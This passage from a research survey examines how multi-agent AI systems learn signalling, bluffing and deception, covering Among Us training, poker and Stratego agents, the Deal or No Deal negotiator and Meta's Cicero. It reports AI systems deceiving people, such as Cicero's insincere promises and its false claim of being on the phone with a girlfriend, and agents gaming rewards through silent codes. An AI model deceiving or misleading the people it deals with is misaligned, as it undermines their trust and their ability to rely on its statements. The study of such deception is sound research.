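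Rewarding agents for influencing each other also produced signalling without a message channel. In an earlier experiment in Cleanup, one agent with an influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so another agent could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of sight. A selfish agent would normally have no reason to reveal an apple to a rival, but this one was rewarded for affecting what the rival did.

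That example also shows that the method is a limited solution to conflicting interests, because the designers changed the incentives. We can't infer from the result whether agents that care only about apples would have learned to communicate. Garrido-Merchán adds that babbling remains an equilibrium even with the new reward, because no message can influence a listener that ignores them all. Once the listener reacts a little, the reward helps the agents move away from babbling.

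A reward for influencing other agents does not require honesty. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that agents receive this reward for affecting others whether or not anyone benefits. Honesty therefore depends on the listener learning, over repeated interactions, whether to trust the speaker. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker who meets a listener only once might benefit from sending unreliable messages.

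### Crewmates and an impostor

In Among Us, a game with secret roles, most players share an interest but don't know who is on the other side. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) trains language models to play a text version with four crewmates and one impostor. The players move around a small grid of rooms and see only what happens in the room they are in. Crewmates try to finish their tasks, but see nothing while working on one. The impostor kills crewmates, but must wait between kills.

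When a player reports a body, each living player sends two messages of up to 20 tokens and then votes. The player with the most votes leaves the game. The crewmates win (reward 1) if they vote out the impostor or finish all the tasks, and lose (reward −1) once only one crewmate is left.

A crewmate can't ignore hostile speakers, because it doesn't know which speakers are hostile. Suppose there are four players and you, a crewmate, saw nothing. Each of the others is the impostor with probability 1/3. One of them, Red, accuses Green. If the other crewmates always know the truth and tell it, while an impostor accuses one of the other three players at random, Green is guilty with probability 3/4 and Red with probability 1/4. The accusation is worth believing even though Red may be lying. If the other crewmates were guessing at random, you would learn nothing from it. An impostor's accusations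 are therefore believable because honest players make similar ones.

Players can also compare some claims with what they saw, which makes the talk less cheap than in Crawford and Sobel's game.

### Separate training for listening and speaking

Winning or losing gives a crewmate little information about which of its messages helped. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals based on the impostor's identity, which the game program records.

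For listening, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for, before the discussion and after each message. These answers don't affect the game. Training then raises the probability the model gives to the true impostor q, by minimising

$$L = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau)$$

where τ is everything the crewmate has seen, done and heard. This is ordinary supervised learning with a correct answer, rather than a reward for an action.

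For speaking, the program adds up the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true impostor. The speaker's reward is the change in this sum, B, from just before its message to just after:

$$r = B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}$$

Sarkar and colleagues reward crewmates only for messages that move other crewmates' beliefs about who the impostor is towards the right answer. If three crewmates assign the true impostor probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 after it, the speaker's reward is the total increase, 0.4. The impostor is trained with the opposite sign, so it gains when its messages lead the crewmates away from the truth. Jaques and colleagues' influence reward, by contrast, is given for any change in behaviour.

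Sarkar and colleagues used RWKV, an open language model with 1.5 billion weights, and compared versions that had received different parts of the training. In the results below, crewmates with four tasks each play on a two-by-two grid against an impostor that had only the listening training.

| Training | Result for the crewmates |
|---|---|
| None (1.5 or 7 billion weights) | Won less than 20% of games |
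| Reinforcement learning on game rewards | Clearly better than both untrained models, but poor at identifying the impostor |
| Listening only | A strong baseline, although it learned neither how to act nor how to discuss |
| Reinforcement learning and listening | A further large improvement |
| Reinforcement learning, listening and speaking | The best result, twice the win rate of reinforcement learning alone |

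The full version also won more than three times as often as the untrained seven-billion-parameter model. The ranking mostly held on other maps and with different numbers of tasks and players.

The listening signal accounts for most of the doubling. Without it, even a model that had already learned to identify the impostor soon lost the ability during reinforcement learning and voted for everyone with equal probability. The speaking reward added less, partly because models trained without it already shared their suspicions. Sarkar and colleagues regard this sharing as an indirect effect of better listening. The same network predicts who the impostor is and writes the messages, so better predictions probably make it more likely to name the impostor.

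"Listening" is a slightly misleading name, though. In a separate test, listening training raised the model's accuracy from 20% to 62%, although the training discussions came from the untrained model, whose messages were mostly unfocused. Much of the improvement must have come from learning to interpret what the crewmate itself had seen, such as who was in the room with the victim. The comparison of win rates doesn't distinguish this improvement from any gained by learning to interpret other players' messages.

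### Accusations, evidence and silence

The untrained model often invented a wider story around the game in its messages. After the full training, crewmates often named the impostor directly, and naming a player generally made others more likely to vote against that player. Crewmates also offered evidence, though some of it was made up. A crewmate might say "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" when the body was in that room, implying that Green had fled.

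These habits are emergent in the sense used here, since neither signal is defined in terms of accusations or evidence. But the speaking reward is close to a direct reward for accusations, and the model had been trained on human text before it played. The discussions are also still crude. For example, one impostor replied "Shut Up!" when accused.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained the two sides in turn against each other. The impostors copied the crewmates' way of talking and accused innocent players in return. This sometimes worked because crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support other players' claims. In one recorded game, the impostor accused an innocent player, who received two of the three votes, and the impostor won. Untrained impostors also behaved this way to some extent against strong crewmates, probably by imitating the messages they had just read.

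Even so, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% after a few rounds in three training runs. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the crewmates' strategy is robust. It did hold up against impostors trained specifically to beat it, which is a better test than a fixed opponent. But those impostors used the same small model and training method, and KataGo's history suggests that a different kind of attacker might do better.

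In some training runs, the crewmates found much easier ways to win. When they all learned together, they sometimes produced only blank lines instead of speaking. The impostor didn't know this convention, so it spoke and everyone voted it out. In other runs, the crewmates all waited in the starting room, where they could witness any murder or vote out whoever left. These strategies won nearly every game in the first round of training.

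Silence served as a code that identified crewmates, but only because the impostor hadn't learned to imitate it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such codes by keeping one crewmate fixed at the listening-only stage. Because that crewmate kept talking, the others could no longer treat speech as proof of guilt.

The game's rewards alone gave the crewmates no reason to keep speaking a language people could follow, so keeping the discussion in English took further constraints. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the agents produced random tokens within a few rounds and stopped improving. They also began using game-action tokens in conversation, until Sarkar and colleagues trained them to predict their next observation as well.

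## Bluffing and concealment without language

In poker and in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, agents can mislead each other through their moves alone, without the words an impostor can use in Among Us.

### Deception defined by its effect

Functional deception is behaviour that tends to give another agent a false belief and that training reinforces because it has this effect. The deceiver need not intend anything. The other agent has a false belief, in this minimal sense, if it acts as if something false were likely, for example by folding against a weak hand as it would against a strong one.

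In a bluff, a player with a weak hand does what players usually do with a strong one. This is functional deception if the player gains from the opponent's false belief, and in Kuhn poker simple arithmetic can show whether that happens. Lying requires a statement with an agreed meaning, which a bet doesn't have. Concealment keeps the opponent uninformed without suggesting anything false, as when a player makes the same move with every card. A beginner who bets a weak card without knowing the rules may also fool an opponent, but this is an error, because the beginner hasn't learned to bet for that effect.

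### The arithmetic of a bluff

In Kuhn poker, the three-card game described earlier, the ante and the bet are one chip each. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn worked out all the equilibria. The table gives the probability of each action, where a can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

| Action | With a jack | With a queen | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens with a bet | a | 0 | 3a |
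| First player checks, then calls a bet | 0 | a + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

A bet with a jack is a bluff. Suppose the second player holds a queen and faces a bet. The first player bets kings three times as often as jacks, so the chance that this bet comes from a jack is a/(a + 3a), or 1/4. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king, for an average of

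$$\tfrac14(+2) + \tfrac34(-2) = -1$$

The second player therefore does equally well by calling or folding. Calling would be better if the first player bluffed more often, and folding would be better if it bluffed less often.

The second player's calls also make the first player indifferent between bluffing and checking with a jack. Checking loses 1 chip. Betting loses 2 chips against a king. Against a queen, it wins 1 chip two-thirds of the time and loses 2 otherwise, which averages 0. The two cards are equally likely, so bluffing loses 1 chip on average, the same as checking.

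These rates depend only on the stakes. If the bet is half the ante, both players in Kuhn's solution bluff a fifth of the time when they hold a jack. If the bet is twice the ante, the game has an equilibrium in which neither player bluffs, because a failed bluff costs too much. A program could play perfectly by storing the few numbers in the table, without modeling the opponent's mind.

*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (Ganzfried, 2021) gives the solution for a version in which a card can be any number between 0 and 1. The first player bets with the highest third of cards and the lowest ninth. After a check, the second player bets with the highest half and the lowest sixth. In both cases, one bet in four is a bluff. The players bluff with their worst cards because a middle card can still win without a bet.

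The second player has to bluff. If it never bets with a jack, the first player can safely fold a queen to any bet, and wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. The first player can conceal its card without bluffing by setting a to 0, because it then checks with every card and its first move reveals nothing. When a is between 0 and 1/3, the first player sometimes bluffs with a jack and sometimes checks with a king as a trap. Ganzfried calls both "elements of deceptive behavior".

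### Learning the right rate

An agent has to learn to bluff at a particular rate, but ordinary policy gradients may circle an equilibrium without settling on it. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which avoids this problem. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the policy did, added up over all rounds of training. At each decision point, CFR chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret.

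Suppose the first player bets with half its jacks, while the second player calls with only 20% of its queens. A bluff then averages −0.8 and a check −1, so the policy averages −0.9. The regret for bluffing rises by 0.1 and the regret for checking falls by 0.1, so the first player bluffs more. The second player's regret for calling with queens then rises, and it calls more often. The policies may keep moving back and forth, but their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

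These regrets are called "counterfactual" because the algorithm weights each one by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that decision point if the player had tried to reach it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping this regret low at every decision point also keeps overall regret low.

Methods based on CFR led to Libratus, which beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Brown and Sandholm extended the approach to six-player poker with Pluribus in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, although playing an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a good result with more than two players. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus won in two experiments. In one, two champions each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. In the other, the program played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Facebook, which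 helped to develop Pluribus, reported that it learned through self-play with no examples or guidance on strategy, so its bluffs are emergent in the sense used here.

Basic CFR stores regrets for every decision point, which is impossible in Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, while a Texas hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible private hands. Stratego players try to capture each other's flag. When one piece attacks another, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board. The strongest piece is the 10, but a spy can capture it by attacking first.

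### DeepNash

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe DeepNash, a DeepMind agent that learned Stratego from random weights. Its training method keeps self-play from cycling by changing the reward. If π is the current policy and ρ a reference policy, player i's reward becomes

$$r_i - \eta \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}$$

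A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and its opponent gains the same amount. With this change, learning settles on a single pair of policies, which becomes the new reference when the process repeats.

In matching pennies, when η = 0.2 and both players' reference policies play heads 99.9% of the time, successive rounds settle on the following probabilities.

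| Round | Row player's heads | Column player's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The latest policies approach the equilibrium, so the agent doesn't need to store or average old ones. The method is only approximate in Stratego, where the agent uses a large neural network.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place in its rankings. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the site by then and that the opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

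### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' own Stratego agent, Ataraxos, also learned from random weights through self-play. DeepNash changes its reference policy during training but keeps the strength of the penalty for departing from it fixed. When Ataraxos trains its move network, the reference is always random play, and the penalty shrinks over time. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also shrinks. At iteration n, the penalty's coefficient is 0.05/n^0.3 and the learning rate is 0.5/n^1.1, limited to between 0.000005 and 0.0001.

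| Training iteration | Penalty coefficient | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
| 42,000 (near the end) | 0.002 | 0.000005 |

Early on, the strong penalty dampens cycles, so the agent can safely take large steps. Later, a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from random play, and the steps must be smaller to keep learning stable. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too quickly, the agent improved fast at first but then lost most of the randomness needed to bluff at the right rate, which often made it easy to exploit.

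After self-play, they trained a separate belief network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. During a game, Ataraxos uses it to choose moves in four steps:

1. It samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. It plays out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each, with the move network choosing for both sides after the first move.
3. It averages the estimated results for each possible first move.
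4. It shifts the move network's probabilities towards the moves with better averages and picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

When the move network and the random policy each give two moves equal probability, the move whose estimated result is 0.02 better, on a scale from −1 to 1, becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other. Search raised the agent's rating from 2,095 to 2,218. It raised the rating only to 2,148 when the agent estimated the hidden pieces by assuming the opponent moved at random, so inferring them from the opponent's play helped.

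Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom Sokota and colleagues describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

### Bluffs and hidden pieces in Stratego

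Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from DeepNash's games against people. In one, DeepNash chased an 8 with an unrevealed scout, a weak piece of rank 2, as a player might with the 10. The opponent apparently took it for the 10, attacked it with the spy and lost the spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that the opponent seems to have read as a bluff, and the 10 captured an 8 that attacked it. In the third bluff, DeepNash brought a scout close to the opponent's 10, as if the scout were a spy. This helped it capture a 5 a few moves later.

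DeepNash also concealed information when doing so meant giving up material. In one position its 9 could have captured a 6, but the policy gave that move zero probability, likely because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8 but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The locations of many of the opponent's strongest pieces were known, while none of DeepNash's remaining pieces had been revealed.

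These are selected examples, and the researchers inferred what the human opponents believed from their moves. Perolat and colleagues say that a human observer might naturally use the terms "deception" and "bluffing". The evidence for Ataraxos is mostly the impressions of players, who found its pieces hard to identify from how they moved. It used some bluffs less often than humans do, and used others that humans consider too risky.

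### Correct frequency or deception

Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* describes bluffing, for Pluribus, as a strategy rather than a lie. On this view, a bluff is just an action that a good policy takes with a certain frequency. Kuhn poker offers some support, because the second player can know the first player's entire policy and still face the same bluffs. The second player's beliefs are also right on average. When it holds a queen and sees a bet, it should think there is a 1/4 chance that the bettor has a jack, which is how often the bettor has one in such hands.

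But when the first player is bluffing, the bet makes the second player's belief less accurate, because it lowers the probability the second player gives to a jack from 1/2. The bluff depends on this mistake. If the second player could see the jack, it would always call with a queen, and betting the jack would lose 2 chips instead of the 1 lost by checking.

At the exact equilibrium, a bluff earns no more than a check, so nothing reinforces it. During training, however, if the agent bluffs too rarely, its opponent learns to fold more often, and bluffing again earns more than checking.

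Biologists use "deception" for animals in a similar way. Harmless hoverflies look like wasps, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps tend to leave the hoverflies alone. A hoverfly doesn't need to understand what birds believe for this to work. The disguise also depends on frequency, because birds have less reason to avoid the pattern if few of the insects with it can sting. The two readings are compatible, because frequency affects how often a bluff or disguise can work, while deception explains why it works at all. Bluffs in Kuhn poker meet the definition of functional deception, and the Stratego examples probably do too.

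### Does the policy represent the opponent's beliefs?

Bluffing doesn't show whether a policy represents what its opponent believes, because a policy can bluff perfectly using only the numbers in the Kuhn table. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) notes that leading equilibrium-based poker programs treat each hand separately and ignore how the opponent played earlier ones. The paper's agent reads the history of past hands, and hiding that history roughly halved its winnings against weak opponents. This is good evidence that the agent adapts to an opponent's habits, such as folding too often, but not that it represents what the opponent believes about a particular card.

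In Stratego, both DeepNash and Ataraxos receive as input the probabilities of each of their own hidden pieces' possible ranks, given what the opponent has seen. These probabilities assume that any legal play was equally likely, so they don't change if a scout that has already moved chases an 8 one square at a time, although a human opponent may now suspect that the scout is a 10. The network would have to work out this suspicion from the record of moves.

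DeepNash's network apparently did this imperfectly. Perolat and colleagues added a hand-written rule for its games, which assumes, for example, that a 10 would attack a known 9 if it could do so safely. If one of DeepNash's pieces passes up such an attack, the rule changes the network's input to show that the opponent can rule out a 10. The rule seemed to improve play against humans, partly by preventing some inconsistent bluffs. So the policy responds to information about what the opponent can know, but the designers supplied that information.

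A stronger test would keep the board and pieces the same and change only what the opponent has seen. A policy that tracks the opponent's beliefs should stop passing off a scout as a 10 once the opponent has seen the scout. But a policy could also learn this as a simple rule about revealed pieces, so the test should include ways for the opponent to gain information that never came up in training, such as letting the opponent look at one hidden piece and telling the agent about it.

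Researchers could also look for a representation of the opponent's beliefs inside the move network. Ataraxos's belief network, run from the opponent's side, can estimate what a well-informed opponent would think about each of the agent's hidden pieces. Researchers could then train a small additional network to predict those estimates from the move network's internal activity. Accurate predictions would show that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. To test whether it does, researchers could alter the activity to match an opponent who had seen through the bluff, while leaving the board unchanged. If the agent then stopped bluffing with that piece, and random changes of similar size did not have this effect, this would be good evidence that its bluffs depend on a representation of the opponent's beliefs.

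## Lying and broken promises in games played in language

Unlike a poker bet, a sentence can be false, and a sentence about the future can be a promise that the speaker later breaks.

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* rules out broken promises by giving Diplomacy agents a protocol for agreeing on joint moves as binding contracts. In ordinary Diplomacy, agreements are not binding. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, point out that players must allow for partners who are dishonest and for partners who change their plans. A partner who makes a promise sincerely and then changes plans breaks the promise without having lied.

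| Speaker's plan when promising | What the speaker then does | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | Keeps it | Honest promise |
| Keep the promise | Breaks it | Change of plan |
| Break the promise | Breaks it | Lie |
| Break the promise | Keeps it | Lie, followed by a change of plan |

A transcript and a list of moves show what a speaker promised and did, but not what it planned when it made the promise. A person's plans are private, but a program can record its plans so that they can be compared with its promises. A promise that contradicts the recorded plan may still be a mistake in wording rather than a lie, and a speaker that changes its plan without telling its partner can mislead the partner without saying anything false.

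### Feigned interest in a negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to bargain in English. Two players divide a total of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items that add up to 10 for the whole set. If the players don't enter the same division at the end, both get nothing.

The network first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between paid workers. Lewis and colleagues then tried two ways of making it pursue points. The first used policy gradient to train the network on its scores against a frozen copy of the imitator. When both sides learned, their language drifted away from English. The second, called rollouts, sampled ten possible messages at each turn, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average score. The table shows results against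 people, counting a failed negotiation as 0.

| Negotiator | Its score | Human's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both methods | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The negotiator that used both methods was the only one to outscore its human partners. But it scored slightly lower than the plain imitator, because so many people preferred no deal to giving in. The simulated partner agreed to a deal 94% of the time, so practicing with it did little to reveal this problem.

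In one dialogue, the two hats were worth 5 points each to this negotiator and everything else was worth nothing. It first offered the human the ball in exchange for the rest, including four books that were worthless to it. When the human refused, it asked for only the hats and got them, scoring the maximum 10 points. Lewis and colleagues found many cases like this and concluded that their agents had learned to deceive without any human design.

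The opening offer wasn't a lie, because it stated nothing false, but it could still give a false impression of what the negotiator valued. (The human's reply was false, since it said the ball would bring them nothing when it was worth 2 points.) Lewis and colleagues give no evidence that training or planning favoured such offers because of that impression. They also don't report how often the plain imitator asked for worthless items, a habit it might have picked up from people who open by demanding nearly everything. They remark that the workers were generally honest, so an imitator would rarely choose a deceptive message, while an agent seeking points might.

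The negotiator also tended to begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. In the human dialogues, these phrases usually came at the end, and Lewis and colleagues suggest that the negotiator therefore used them to get its offer accepted.

### How Cicero planned and talked

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a system that plays Diplomacy with full conversation between players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes one part that chooses moves and another that writes messages about them. Much of the system learned from human games on the website webDiplomacy.

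| Part | Job | Learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model (2.7 billion weights) | Writes messages that fit a given plan | Internet text, then 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games |
| Intent model | Works out which moves a human message refers to | Human games, restricted to turns that looked truthful |
| Human-move model | Predicts what people would do after a conversation | Human games |
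| Value model | Estimates each player's expected score | Self-play without conversation, kept close to human play |

During a turn, Cicero repeats the following steps:

1. It predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations, then shifts these predictions towards moves that would benefit that player.
2. It chooses its own best moves in response.
3. It gives the dialogue model an "intent", consisting of its own planned moves and the moves it would like its partner to make. It picks the partner's moves from those the partner is likely to accept.
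4. The dialogue model writes a message, and a set of filters accepts or rejects it.
5. After each message it sends or receives, Cicero computes the plan again. At the deadline, it plays the latest version.

To learn to write messages that fit an intent, the dialogue model needed human messages labelled with the moves they were about. Players' actual moves were poor labels because players lie and change their minds. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained an intent model only on turns in which an automatic lie detector classified the player as truthful about their orders. The intent model's labels matched the content of messages 97% of the time in a small test. The dialogue model was then trained on messages with these labels, without the restriction to truthful turns.

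Experts judged 93% of the unfiltered messages from Cicero's dialogue model consistent with the plan the model was given. One filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught 65% of them in a test. Another rejected messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as one telling a player which territory Cicero was about to attack. Cicero's designers therefore made it conceal some information, while trying to keep its messages true.

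Two features of the design left room for broken promises. Only the planned moves for the current turn came from the planner. The moves for later turns, which a message might also promise, came from a model that imitated people. And when Cicero chose its own moves, it maximised

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

Here u is Cicero's expected score from moves a if the others play as predicted, and τ is the probability that a human would make those moves after the same conversation. Suppose people in Cicero's position would keep a promise 90% of the time and make a particular treacherous move 1% of the time. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × log 90, or about 0.0135. If scores are shares of the game's total, Cicero betrays its partner whenever doing so gains it more than about 1.4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues note that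 Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships in the long run, so its planning gave little or no weight to a lost reputation.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its 82 opponents learned only afterwards that they had played a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the humans, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

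### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". One of the researchers, Mike Lewis, also said that it would never intentionally backstab. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, a survey that the journal Patterns published in 2024, disagreed. They read transcripts of Cicero's games and called it an "expert liar", giving these examples:

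- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection against any such invasion. After England had accepted the promise, Cicero let Germany know that the two of them could attack.
- Again as France, it agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to attack first.
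- After a technical failure had stopped it from playing for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Meta replied that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy, a game that openly allows lying. This doesn't address the charge that Meta had misdescribed Cicero, though it may reassure people who worry about other uses of the models.

The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia could both be changes of plan, since Cicero recomputed its plan after every message. Park and colleagues treat these as betrayals rather than promises that were insincere from the start. They argue that the North Sea promise is different because Cicero made it after arranging the attack with Germany. The order of the messages is good evidence that the promise was false when Cicero made it.

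Cicero's attack on England after reassuring it is weaker evidence of what Park and colleagues call premeditation. Cicero considered only the current turn when planning its conversations, so its planner couldn't represent a scheme to win England's trust and exploit it several turns later. The dialogue model had read many conversations in which human players reassured someone they were about to attack, and it may have imitated them. Park and colleagues relied on the transcripts, but Cicero also computed an intent for every message, and a log of those intents could show whether the attack was already planned when it wrote to England.

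The girlfriend message was false. It wasn't about moves, so the method for keeping messages consistent with Cicero's plan couldn't correct it. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human, but it most likely came from the excuses people make to each other online.

These examples are enough to reject the claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab, unless "intentionally" has a very unusual meaning. A handful of examples can't show whether Cicero was "largely honest", because that depends on how often it deceived people.

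### How often Cicero broke its word

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero. The people knew that some of their opponents were programs. The researchers used a language parser to translate messages into moves, and counted a commitment as broken if the promised move wasn't among the sender's final orders.

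| Sender | Recipient | Messages that led to a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.5% |
| Human | Cicero | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Human | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 0.57% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero, but each human broke an average of 1.4 commitments per game and Cicero 1.3. The gap is wider per message because Cicero sent about 205 messages per game and each human about 107. The counts are also rough. In a test, only about half of the commitments that the parser flagged as broken really were, and it missed promises about alliances that didn't mention specific moves.

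The measure doesn't separate lies from changes of plan. The human players marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero and 45 to each other as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's intents, which could provide a similar check, but used them to measure persuasion.

Players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of dishonesty, since players recognised only five of the lies that other people told them.

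Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but deception probably contributed little to those wins. Human players adopted 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions for moves they hadn't planned, compared with 21.1% of such suggestions from other humans. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which is indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Calling Cicero an "expert liar" therefore overstates its skill, although some of what it told people was false.

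### Vague impostors in Among Us

Cicero learned its language from people who played Diplomacy. General-purpose language models can play games with hidden roles without being trained on them. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text games of Among Us, with four to eight players controlled by Llama 3.2. The prompt explained the rules and each player's role.

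Another model, Gemini, sorted deceptive messages into three types. Falsification means stating something false, such as an invented alibi. Concealment means leaving out relevant facts. Equivocation means being vague or noncommittal, as in "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

| Type | Share of deceptive messages |
|---|---|
| Equivocation | 91.2% |
| Falsification | 2.2% |
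| Concealment | 0.7% |
| Unclassified or missing | 6.0% |

None of the three types predicted who won. Impostors won more often than crewmates overall, but the number of impostors explained much more of the result than anything they said. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but doesn't penalize vagueness. Their experiment can't confirm this because they tested only one model and didn't compare it with a version that lacked safety training.

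A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the impostors rarely asserted anything, so they had few chances to say something false. About 98% of all messages were directives, such as a proposal to check a room together, and only 1.7% of the impostors' messages asserted a fact. Gemini also labelled many of the crewmates' messages as equivocation, although crewmates have no role to hide, so the label probably covers ordinary vagueness too.

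Milkowski and Weninger also report that equivocation increased under social pressure, based on a correlation of 0.56 between the number of ejections in a game and the amount of equivocation. But games with more ejections have more meetings and therefore more messages of every kind, so the rate of equivocation per message would be better evidence.

### Rewards for winning, reading and steering

Training can teach language models to play these games better, but the results depend heavily on the reward. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first trained one player with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. The other players were fixed language models, and the trained player's role varied from game to game.

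| Game | Win rate during training |
|---|---|
| Avalon | Rose from 23% to 39%, averaging 25% |
| Werewolf | Peaked at 88%, ended at 38% |
| One Night Werewolf | Averaged 52%, ended near where it started |
| Secret Hitler | Averaged 61%, ended at 63% |
| Spyfall | Averaged 40%, ended at 50% |
| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | Peaked at 75%, ended at 50% |

As with Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates, the player could learn little from a win or loss about which messages had helped. Training on wins and losses worked better when a single decision mattered most. In Avalon, the evil side can still win after losing the missions if its Assassin identifies Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil. A model that always played the Assassin improved steadily when trained on wins and losses alone, and it also learned to say very little until the final choice.

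Zhang and colleagues then rewarded specific skills. They trained models to read roles by rewarding correct guesses about which side each player was on. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. They trained models to steer votes using the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf does. The Minion picked an innocent player to blame and earned reward when others voted for that player rather than the werewolf. The share of votes that went to the Minion's target rose by 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B and only 2.1% for Qwen3-4B.

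Finally, they trained all the players on one side together, combining rewards for reading roles and influencing decisions with rewards for events such as voting out an opponent. They recorded wins but did not use them as the main reward.

| Game | Win rate at the start | Win rate late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, six players | About 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Werewolf, nine players | About 10% | 95–100% |
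| Avalon | Near zero | 65–75% |

The good side trained in nine-player Werewolf also won between 72% and 96% of games against nine models playing the werewolves, with 100 games against each.

The win-or-loss experiments differed from the later runs in more than the reward. They trained one player in changing roles, while the later runs trained a whole side, which has far more control over a vote. Zhang and colleagues say that a win-or-loss reward was also unstable in preliminary runs that trained a whole side, but they don't give those results. The new reward was also closely tied to winning, since the good side in Werewolf wins by voting out the werewolves. The safest conclusion is that agents learn these games more reliably from rewards closer to the decisions, which agrees with Sarkar and colleagues' experience of training crewmates.

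Blinded raters scored complete games on a five-point scale. Training raised the overall rating from 1.43 to 2.52, a clear gain, though the final score is still mediocre. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited people, but one of their checks implies that the model Qwen3.7-Plus supplied some of the ratings.

### What "emergent" lying means

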